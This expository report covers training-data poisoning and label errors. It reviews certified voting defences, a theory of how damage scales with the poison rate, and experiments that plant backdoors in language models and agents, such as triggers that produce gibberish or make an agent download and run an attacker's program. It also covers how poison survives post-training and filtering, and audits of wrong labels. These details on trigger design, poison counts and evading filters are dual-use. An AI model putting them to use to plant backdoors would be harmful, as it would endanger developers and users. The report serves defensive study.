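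The guarantee also applies if forgers had already inserted up to 44 records before training. The bank would then know that the honest data alone would have led to the same decision, but not that the decision was correct, since 170 models can make the same mistake. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the method also covers backdoors, assuming the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison.

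The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each of the bank's models learns from about 400 records instead of 100,000. A guarantee against r insertions needs at least 2r votes, so stronger protection means more subsets and less data in each. The amount of protection possible depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against more than 500 inserted images. That takes at least 1,000 subsets averaging 60 images or fewer, which is enough to learn something useful about digits. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they could guarantee half of the predictions against only nine insertions.

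*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If this is right, partition voting with the most data-efficient learning method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and tasks that need a lot of data would be inherently easier to poison.

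The problem is somewhat easier when attackers can change only the labels. In a variant by Levine and Feizi, every model trains on all the images but uses only the labels in its own subset.

Training 250 models on small subsets of the data may take little more computation than training one model on all of it, but every prediction then requires running all 250. Both steps are impractical for large language models, because their quality depends on learning from enormous amounts of text and each answer already takes a lot of computation.

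### How quality falls as poison increases

Language model developers normally train a single model on all their data, so they need to know how much a given poison rate will hurt it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, combined a mathematical answer with training runs. They trained models in the style of OLMo, an open model family, in five sizes from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. The clean data were web text, and the poison was invented chats in which a user typed a rare character ten times. The assistant answered with random gibberish in one version and with a French translation of an English document in the other.

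The researchers inserted these chats at random positions and kept all of the clean text. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design and training length by measuring perplexity on clean text that neither had seen. A model with a perplexity of 20 is on average as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. If poisoning raises perplexity from 20 to 21, the relative harm Δ is 5%.

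Standard theory makes a definite prediction about Δ. Call the parameters of the clean model θ₀, and suppose that they minimise its loss on clean data, like a ball at rest at the bottom of a bowl. Poison at rate ε adds a sideways push of about εg, where g is the slope of the loss on the poisoned examples at θ₀. The curvature of the bowl, which the matrix H describes, resists the push. The ball comes to rest again where the two forces balance:

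θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

The parameters thus move in proportion to the poison rate, and furthest in the directions where the clean data constrain them least. Influence functions, which trace a model's behaviour to individual training examples, use the same formula.

The harm at first grows more slowly than the shift, because a smooth loss is flat at its minimum. A small shift raises the clean loss in proportion to the square of the shift, and hence to ε². The mean in the earlier example behaves this way because it minimises the average squared distance to the data. With forged values at 1,000, a poison rate of 1% moves the mean by 10 and makes the squared error 100, while a rate of 0.5% moves it by 5 and makes the squared error 25.

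Halder and colleagues proved that the rule is very general. Whenever the loss is smooth in the mathematical sense of being analytic, and the clean model sits at a proper minimum, harm can follow only whole-number powers of ε, and the leading power is normally 2. Their language models did not fit. Harm approximately followed a power law

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

in which a was not a whole number, and both a and C changed with model size and training time. The exponent matters a good deal to a developer who is deciding how thoroughly to filter. Cutting the poison rate tenfold reduces the harm 100-fold if a is 2, about 32-fold if a is 1.5, and only tenfold if a is 1.

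Their explanation starts from heavy-tailed data, in which rare and extreme examples carry much of the information. Imagine a statistician who limits the damage from outliers by clipping every value at a cutoff τ. A high cutoff preserves more of the rare honest information but gives poisoned examples more influence. Suppose that the error from lost information shrinks like τ^(−β) and the error from poison grows like ετ^γ. The two balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the harm, which goes as the square of the error, then follows

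Δ ∝ ε^(2β/(β+γ))

With β = 3 and γ = 1, for example, the exponent is 1.5. As the tail becomes lighter, β grows and the exponent returns to 2.

Halder and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simplified regression problem, where the exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter. For one moderately heavy tail, the exponent is 1 when data are abundant relative to the number of parameters and 0.5 when they are scarce. Simulations matched both values. When data are scarce, a parameter may depend on only a few clean examples, and one poisoned example can outweigh them. When data are abundant, poisoned examples affect every parameter, but far more clean examples dilute their effect. In this model, a large dataset therefore protects a parameter only if enough of the clean data bear on it.

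The researchers propose that training time replaces the cutoff in a real language model. Training settles the parameters determined by common patterns faster than those that depend on rare ones. Longer training therefore captures more of the rare honest patterns, but it also gives poisoned data more time to affect the model where honest data is scarce. In a model of about 168 million parameters, the researchers measured how strongly the data constrained different directions and found signs of the heavy tail that their explanation depends on.

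The power law is an experimental finding, but its explanation is still a hypothesis. The exact results are for the simplified regression, and applying them to language models requires assuming that the training runs ended near the time when the two effects balance. A simpler possible explanation is that training usually stops before the model reaches a minimum, which adds a term proportional to ε. Over a limited range, a mixture of ε and ε² can look like a fractional power. Halder and colleagues considered such a term and argue that it does not explain the exponents of their larger models. They also say that very low poison rates need further experiments.

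Backdoor attacks operate at those low rates, and Δ would be a poor measure of their effect even if the law held, because it measures a model's general quality on clean text, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. Souly and co-authors reported in 2025 that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes, which suggests that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than the poisoning rate.

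### From bounds to expected loss

All of these results take the amount of corruption as given. They describe what happens if an adversary controls 1% of the data or inserts 45 records, but not how likely that is. The bank's guarantee against 44 or 45 insertions is useful if a corrupt clerk could slip in a dozen records, and nearly useless if a data broker could add thousands. Its usefulness therefore depends on who supplies the records and who checks them.

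The theorems also concern how many errors a model makes, whereas risk depends on what the errors cost. Suppose that forgers control 1% of the bank's training data and the resulting model misjudges 1% of 100,000 applications. If these 1,000 applications are fraudulent and the bank approves them for $20,000 each, it could lose $20 million. If they come from honest customers whom the bank turns away, at a cost of $500 in lost profit each, it loses $500,000, a fortieth as much.

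## Experiments that poison training data

Theorems bound the harm that a given amount of corrupted data can do. Researchers can also measure the harm directly by poisoning a training set, training a model on it and testing whether the attack worked.

### How researchers test an attack

A poisoning experiment needs at least two models. Researchers train one on clean data and another on the same data with poison mixed in, keeping the design, training length and other settings the same. They then count how often each model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. The clean model is needed because the behaviour may occur without poisoning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their smallest poisoned model preferred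 the favoured company in 73.9% of comparisons, but a clean model of the same size did so in 55.3%, so the poison accounted for only 18.6 percentage points.

Researchers repeat the training at several poison rates or poison counts to find the smallest amount of poison that works. For backdoor attacks, they also test the model on inputs without the trigger, because an attack that changes the model's behavior on ordinary inputs would soon attract attention.

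In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) list the usual measures of a poisoning attack: attack success, performance on clean inputs, efficiency (how much data the attacker must alter), persistence through further training, and stealth. They warn that researchers have used "stealthiness" to mean several things, including that the poison is hard to detect and that it makes up a small fraction of the data. They also separate data poisoning from attacks in which the adversary controls the training procedure as well, and only data poisoning is relevant to how much risk comes from data.

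The probability that a backdoor causes a loss has four factors:

p = P(attempt) × P(entry) × P(learning) × P(trigger)

These are the probabilities that someone attempts the attack, that enough poison reaches the training set, that the model learns the behaviour and keeps it until release, and that the trigger then occurs in use. Each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Because researchers insert the poison and supply the trigger themselves, their success rates estimate only the third, P(learning).

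### The first attacks on pretraining

Early experiments on language models mostly targeted the small datasets used in post-training, because pretraining a large model is expensive. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Wan and co-authors needed only about 100 poisoned examples to make a model fail on any input containing a chosen phrase.

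Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison pretraining data and measure the effect on the finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments), of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave the models ordinary post-training for helpfulness and safety.

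The team tested four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat confidential text from its instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards a product or a false claim, such as California being larger than Texas.

The gibberish attack survived post-training almost intact. With the trigger present, up to 100% of answers were gibberish, and without it the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. The attack still worked when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, or about a million tokens. The attacks that made models leak instructions or adopt false beliefs also survived. The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not, as safety training left the poisoned models no less safe than clean ones by the team's measure.

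It was unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. According to Abbas and colleagues, Bowen and co-authors found in 2024 that a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. But Bowen's team fine-tuned models, which means training already trained models further on a small dataset, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that pretraining from scratch works differently. In the Zhang team's own runs, making a model leak its instructions was the only attack that clearly became easier with model size.

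Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so a poison rate of 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. Their experiment therefore could not show whether the attacks depended on the rate or on the number of poisoned tokens.

### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The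 team ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The attack was again a backdoor that produces gibberish. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text had visibly broken down by then. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

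Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the corpus for the largest. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, even though the poison rate was more than 20 times lower. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

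Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned examples by clean text. Another possible reason, consistent with the theory of Halder and colleagues, is that even large amounts of clean text without the trigger give the model almost no evidence against the planted rule.

The team then varied other conditions in experiments that needed less compute. They continued training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

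Models adjust their parameters once per batch of training examples, and attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. In one test with batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the attack needed about four batches of 1,024, or roughly 4,100 examples. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one attack under one set of conditions.

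Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They fitted a formula to the results:

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵇ)

Here S is the attack success rate as a fraction, n is the number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and only about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The team cautions that other formulas could fit the same results.

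They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch languages. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

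The main limitation of the pretraining result is that the attack only made the model produce gibberish, which could disrupt a service but would not help anyone steal money or take over a computer. Gibberish may also be unusually easy to teach, since the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that more complex behaviour might need more data.

### A backdoor that takes action

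In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a far more harmful payload on an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to download a program from the attacker's server and run it on the user's machine. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

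In one experiment, researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning on good answers, preference training on comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

The team compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could occur naturally on a targeted organisation's computers, so P(trigger) might be high without the attacker doing anything more. For each trigger, they gave the finished agents about 1,000 prompts and ran each prompt 32 times. The table shows averages over three training runs.

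| Model size | Natural trigger: tries that succeeded | Natural trigger: prompts with a success in 32 tries | Rare trigger: tries that succeeded | Rare trigger: prompts with a success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Clean models never issued the malicious command, and the finished poisoned agents issued it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. After pretraining, the largest averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for its clean counterpart, so those scores would not have revealed the backdoor.

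Hu and colleagues emphasise the figure for 32 tries because a deployed agent may meet a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But the tries are not independent. In one of the runs with the largest model and the rare trigger, 3.96% of tries succeeded. If every prompt had had that chance, the share of prompts with at least one success would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0396)³² ≈ 73%

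The actual share was 20%. The successes came mostly from a minority of vulnerable prompts, and repeating the others would have helped the attacker little. An estimate of loss should therefore account for which tasks users give the agent as well as how many.

Success also varied greatly between training runs. For the middle-sized model with the natural trigger, the share of vulnerable prompts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% when only the random seed changed. The form of the poisoned documents mattered even more. The table shows results for the more effective of two forms. With the other, the largest model's share of vulnerable prompts fell from 92.7% to 3.2%, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a model resists poisoning.

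The researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. They are extrapolating from three small models. All three trained on the same corpus, so the smallest saw about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. This difference could explain some of the apparent effect of size.

### Rate versus count

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses, in single training runs. The next table compares some of these runs with the results of Souly and colleagues. For the agents, it shows the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries, measured after all post-training.

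| Experiment | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned tokens | Poison rate | Documents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 0.6 billion parameters, gibberish | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% | 250 | Backdoor worked |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters, gibberish | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% | 250 | Backdoor worked |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare trigger | 100 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
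| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare trigger | 100 billion | 10 million | 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare trigger | 100 billion | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, natural trigger | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 250 | 0% |

In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a poisoning rate of 0.0005% amounts to 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues used. Their attack worked on every model, while the other attack, with a similar amount of poisoned text, worked on 1.4% of prompts. That 1.4% represents about 22 successes in 32,000 tries. The effect is probably real, since the same model never issued the command without the trigger, but it is very weak.

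The comparison also depends on whether "count" means tokens or documents. The documents in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment were about 200 tokens long, while those in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment averaged 1,680. Hu and colleagues tested 250 documents in five runs across all three model sizes, and the backdoor failed every time, but those documents contained only about an eighth as much text as Souly's 250.

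The two sets of results are compatible because Souly and colleagues measured a simple behaviour immediately after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured a specific action after three further stages of training. The newer work shows that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues does not settle whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data for complex behaviour. They added 50,000 documents containing a rare trigger to corpora of 15 billion, 40 billion and 100 billion tokens, each used to train a different size of model. The resulting agents ran a malicious program on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, respectively. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share explains this pattern, which may be largely chance because there was only one run per model size.

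The estimated risk depends heavily on whether an attack requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, about 38 times the largest that Souly and colleagues used, an attacker would still need only 250 documents if the number is what matters. If the attack requires a rate of 0.00016%, the attacker would need about 9,600. At the 0.1% rate used in the main agent experiment, the attacker would need 10 billion tokens, or 50 million documents of 200 tokens each.

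Suppose that 100 people want to poison this corpus and each could get 1,000 documents into it. All of them could attempt the attack if it takes 250 documents, but none could do it alone if it takes 9,600. The same laboratory result would therefore imply a serious risk or almost none, depending on how the analyst extrapolates it. A larger corpus makes a model safer if the attack requires a fixed share of the documents, but more exposed if it requires a fixed number, because the attacker has more places to put them.

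For simple backdoors, the evidence suggests that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data (the poison rate). This evidence covers four model sizes, several amounts of clean data and two stages of training, but no experiment has tested the finding on a corpus of trillions of tokens. Halder and colleagues also found that damage to a model's general quality does follow the poison rate. Degrading a model for everyone is therefore probably harder than planting a single hidden response.

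### What survives post-training

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, so a behaviour planted at that stage matters only if it persists through later training. Experiments have produced different results on how often that happens.

Hu and colleagues' backdoor became stronger during the first stage of post-training. With the natural trigger, the largest model ran the program on 30.2% of prompts before this stage and 92.0% after it. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. Clean training taught it this format, in which the backdoor could operate. The later stages hardly changed the result. Testing only the pretrained model would have understated the danger.

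Souly and colleagues found the opposite with their language-switching backdoor. They trained the poisoned models further on examples meant to simulate safety training, in which the user wrote in German and the model answered in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and for the Pythia model the rate fell almost to zero. They say they have not shown an attack that survives realistic post-training.

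These results may differ because only some of the training covered the behaviour that the attacker had planted. The simulated safety training corrected that behaviour. The safety training in Zhang and colleagues' experiment covered harmful requests, and the attack that disappeared was the harmful-compliance one. Hu and colleagues' agents trained on ordinary tasks unrelated to the trigger. If this explanation is right, post-training defends well against misbehaviour that developers can predict, but poorly against a backdoor whose purpose they have not guessed.

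In the experiment on company preferences, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. At a poison rate of 0.1%, fine-tuning reduced the smallest model's bias from 18.6 points to 7.4 and the largest model's from 19.0 to 2.6. Larger models thus lost more of the poison's effect, whereas in the agent experiment they kept more. The payloads were very different, and the ranges of model sizes barely overlap. Nobody has yet run both attacks through the same training process, so it is too early to assume that persistence generally rises or falls with model size.

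The order of the data also matters. In the pretraining experiments, the poison was spread randomly through the corpus. This is reasonable if the attacker cannot control the order, but it may not match how developers train. Many now finish with a stage that emphasises high-quality text, so an attacker's web pages would mostly come before it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on enough clean data afterwards brought the attack's success close to zero. Continued pretraining on clean text also weakened the backdoor, though slowly. Hu and colleagues list the effect of a final high-quality stage as an open question.

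### Filtering and deduplication

The pretraining experiments described so far begin with the poison already in the corpus. In practice, a crawler must first collect the poison, which must then get past the developer's filters. An attacker cannot know in advance which pages a developer will use. The cost of placing text where crawlers will find it depends on the data supply chain, but researchers can test the filters separately.

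Graf and colleagues took real web pages, replaced some of the readers' comments with poisoned ones, and ran the pages through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The filters dropped pages that broke simple rules about length or repetition, pages that were not in English, and pages that a classifier rated as low quality. The fractions that passed each stage were 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1%:

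0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 5.5%

Removing duplicate documents made no further difference. The filters rejected more than 94% of the poisoned pages, but they hardly distinguished them from unpoisoned ones. The same kinds of page with their original comments passed only 7.2% of the time, because the filters were rejecting mediocre web pages in general.

The value of such a filter again depends on whether poison is measured as a rate or a count. Among these pages, the filter removes honest and poisoned text in similar proportions, so it lowers the poison rate by only about a quarter. It reduces the poison count much more. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the final corpus would have to get poison onto about 4,500 collected pages (250 / 0.055 ≈ 4,500). Having to do 18 times as much work might deter a casual attacker, but probably not one who posts comments automatically.

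Filters work much better on text that looks unnatural. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) devised an attack in which the planted behaviour never appears in the training data, so searching the corpus for it would find nothing. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, then used their own model to construct other texts that would push a new model towards the same association. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough.

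The poisoning was partly meant to protect data. A publisher could add such texts to a dataset and later test whether a company had trained a model on it. The test checks whether each token of the secret response is among the 20 that the model ranks as most likely to come next. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so for a model that had not trained on the dataset, the probability of a match would be 20/49,136, or about 0.04%, for any given secret token. A model with 1.4 billion parameters produced so many matches that the probability of getting them by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵.

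The constructed texts were mostly nonsense, though, and a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. The attacker also has to know how the target model divides text into tokens, and has to pay for training a model. The experiment shows that a developer cannot always find a backdoor by searching for the harmful output, but it does not show that the attack would get through an ordinary pipeline.

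Poison written as plain prose is harder to filter out. Hu and colleagues varied the topics and styles of their poisoned documents, so the documents contained few of the repetitions that deduplication removes. They argue that filters would miss most of these documents, and that a filter must be nearly perfect when a small amount of poison is enough. This is plausible but untested, because they added the poison after the corpus had gone through its usual filtering.

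Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the less natural poison, including gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. Rewriting might therefore stop the attack that needs the fewest documents but let through many of the false claims, which could mislead many users.

### Benchmarks for poisoned fine-tuning

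A company that adapts an existing model may use only a few thousand examples, some of them downloaded from strangers. At that scale, it matters less whether an attack requires a fixed percentage or a fixed number of poisoned examples, because even 1% of the data is only a few dozen examples.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this situation. They fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The attack had no trigger phrase. It aimed to make the model mention something the attacker chose, such as a particular year or country, whenever it performed one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title.

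On the poem task, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average. For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective of 16 versions succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the highest success rate was 91.5%. The unwanted content appeared in about 0.5% of answers to other tasks. The attack succeeded less often on two story-writing tasks, averaging 22.0% and 12.3%.

Whether to use the average or the maximum in a risk estimate depends on the attacker. An attacker who can test many versions on a similar model beforehand may come close to the maximum, while one with only one attempt should expect a result nearer the average.

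The models could also generalise from a few examples. In one version, the 10 poisoned examples mentioned seven different years from a certain range. The resulting models used 39 different years on average, and 82% of the years in their output had not appeared in the poisoned examples. A developer who found those examples and blocked the seven years would have stopped only a small part of the attack.

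Model size did not predict success, contrary to the findings of Bowen and of Hu and colleagues. The training method appeared to matter far more. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of additional parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and only 4.7% when the researchers updated the whole model. They think that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison's influence. However, they also used a learning rate ten times higher with LoRA, and Souly and colleagues had found that a higher rate alone makes an attack much easier. It will remain unclear how much protection full fine-tuning offers until someone repeats the comparison with matched settings.

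Another benchmark, PoisonBench, which Fu and co-authors released in 2024, tests the effects of poisoning people's comparisons between answers. According to Abbas and colleagues, it showed that small amounts of poison could change a model's behaviour and that backdoors sometimes responded to variations of the trigger. In their own experiment, Abbas and colleagues used a dialect as the trigger, fine-tuning two Llama models on examples that paired African American English with toxic answers. The models became more toxic towards users of that dialect but changed little for users of standard English, so an average over all users would have hidden much of the harm.

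### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filters and human reviewers check the content of the data for problems. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors described an effect they called subliminal learning, which could defeat any such inspection. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their design. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. Although the data never mentioned cats, the student sometimes acquired the obsession, naming cats as its favourite animal or working them into its replies.

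Cloud and co-authors found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another team reproduced it in a Google Gemma model. These experiments transferred a harmless trait, and nobody was trying to attack a real system. But developers often train models on the output of other models, and an attacker who controlled the teacher model might pass on a harmful trait in the same way.

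The extent of the danger is disputed. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is correct, the effect may pose little threat to pretraining or to fine-tuning that updates the whole model, though many companies use LoRA because it is cheap. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether the results on its models fit this explanation. Inspecting the data would not be enough to protect developers who are exposed to the effect. They would also need to know which model produced the data and what instructions that model had received.

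## Experiments and audits on wrong labels

Most of the attacks described so far added new text to a training set. A person who labels data can instead do harm by attaching wrong labels to genuine examples. Wrong labels are also common in datasets that nobody has attacked, so researchers can measure how often they occur.

Some wrong labels come from annotators' occasional mistakes. Others are systematic. For example, a faulty import script might record every late repayment as a default. Still others come from attackers, who choose which labels to flip. Extra data can outweigh scattered errors but not errors concentrated on one kind of case. A systematic mistake can therefore do as much harm as an attack, and the overall error rate is a poor measure of the harm from either.

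### Ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid online workers independently reviewed each one, except in the two largest collections, where they reviewed only a sample. Workers could choose the given label, the algorithm's alternative, both or neither. The team counted an error when fewer than three of the five accepted the given label. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspect labels they reviewed as errors.

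The error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles. In ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels, or 5.8%.

These figures are minimums because the workers checked only images that the algorithm had flagged. Experts later reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, spending 67 seconds on each compared with the workers' five, and rejected 16% of the labels that the algorithm had not flagged. Unflagged images make up 89% of the set, so these errors add about 14 percentage points to the error rate and bring it close to 20%.

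Much of that 20% is ambiguity, though. A photograph may show two objects when the label names one. Only 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors had a clear replacement, as did 3.2% of the unsuspected images. The share of ImageNet labels that are plainly wrong is then about

1,428/50,000 + 0.89 × 3.2% ≈ 5.7%

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image classifiers, but it greatly changed their ranking on the corrected images alone. On those images, NASNet-large, a big network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the annotators' habitual mistakes. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of correctable errors in the test set rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

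This reversal is partly arithmetic, because a model that matches an image's old, wrong label must miss the corrected one. The team had also used a ResNet-50 to find the ImageNet errors and suggest replacements, which may have favoured similar models. The result is still a warning for anyone whose data are messier than ImageNet, since the model with the best score may be the one that best reproduces the labelling errors.

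### How confident learning finds suspects

The algorithm behind the audit is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed for data with no record of who assigned each label. Applied to the bank's loan records, it works as follows:

1. Engineers split the loans into parts and train a model on all but one part, which it then predicts. They repeat this for each part, so that every loan gets probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
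2. They set a threshold for each label: the average probability that the model gives to that label among the loans that carry it. Suppose this is 0.90 for "repaid" and 0.60 for "defaulted".
3. They compare each loan's probabilities with the thresholds. A loan labelled "repaid" with a 65% probability of default passes the threshold for "defaulted", so its estimated true label is "defaulted". If a loan passes several thresholds, the most probable label wins. If it passes none, it stays out of the count.
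4. They count the loans by given label and estimated true label.

Separate thresholds are needed because models are often more confident about some labels than others. With invented figures for 9,000 loans labelled "repaid" and 1,000 labelled "defaulted", the count might be:

| Given label | Estimated "repaid" | Estimated "defaulted" |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 5,820 | 180 |
| Defaulted | 40 | 760 |

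The 180 and the 40 are suspects. Scaling each row up to include the uncounted loans gives an estimate of all the errors:

(180/6,000) × 9,000 + (40/800) × 1,000 = 270 + 50 = 320

The estimated error rate is 3.2%. The bank can drop the suspects before training or pay someone to check them.

The method assumes that the chance of a labeling mistake depends only on the true label, as in the random noise of Angluin and Laird. An attacker has good reason to break that assumption. If forgers mark every loan that lists one fictitious employer as repaid, the model learns the pattern from some of those loans and confidently predicts repayment for the rest. These predictions match the forged labels, so the method does not flag the loans.

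Even honest human errors are harder to find than random ones. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the label errors that confident learning found in the CIFAR-10 photographs and those that people recognised. The detector in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one more than 99% of the time when researchers had flipped the labels at random, but 90% to 97% of the time when annotators had made the mistakes.

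Estimating an error rate is much cheaper than finding the errors. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes an audit of 301,353 word labels in news text, 1.2% of them wrong, in which the best-performing method typically reached its target precision after about 280 checks. Such a sample would be poor protection against an attacker. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and co-authors, about 20 poisoned examples among 100,000 gave a backdoor a success rate of 50%. The probability that 280 random checks would hit even one of 20 such examples is

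1 − (1 − 20/100,000)²⁸⁰ ≈ 5.4%

### Answer keys for language models

Tests for language models have answer keys instead of category labels, and recent audits found high error rates in some of these tests. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions fixed only the explanation, which does not affect scores. Models typically gained 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised test, and 30 to 40 on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The models' ranking stayed the same apart from one broken tie. The reviewers used model answers to spot doubtful questions, which could bias the corrections towards answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

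The research company FutureHouse had earlier found that published evidence contradicted 29% of the test's text-only chemistry and biology answers, according to the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the test. A search for questions that current models fail will also turn up some that they fail because the answer key is wrong.

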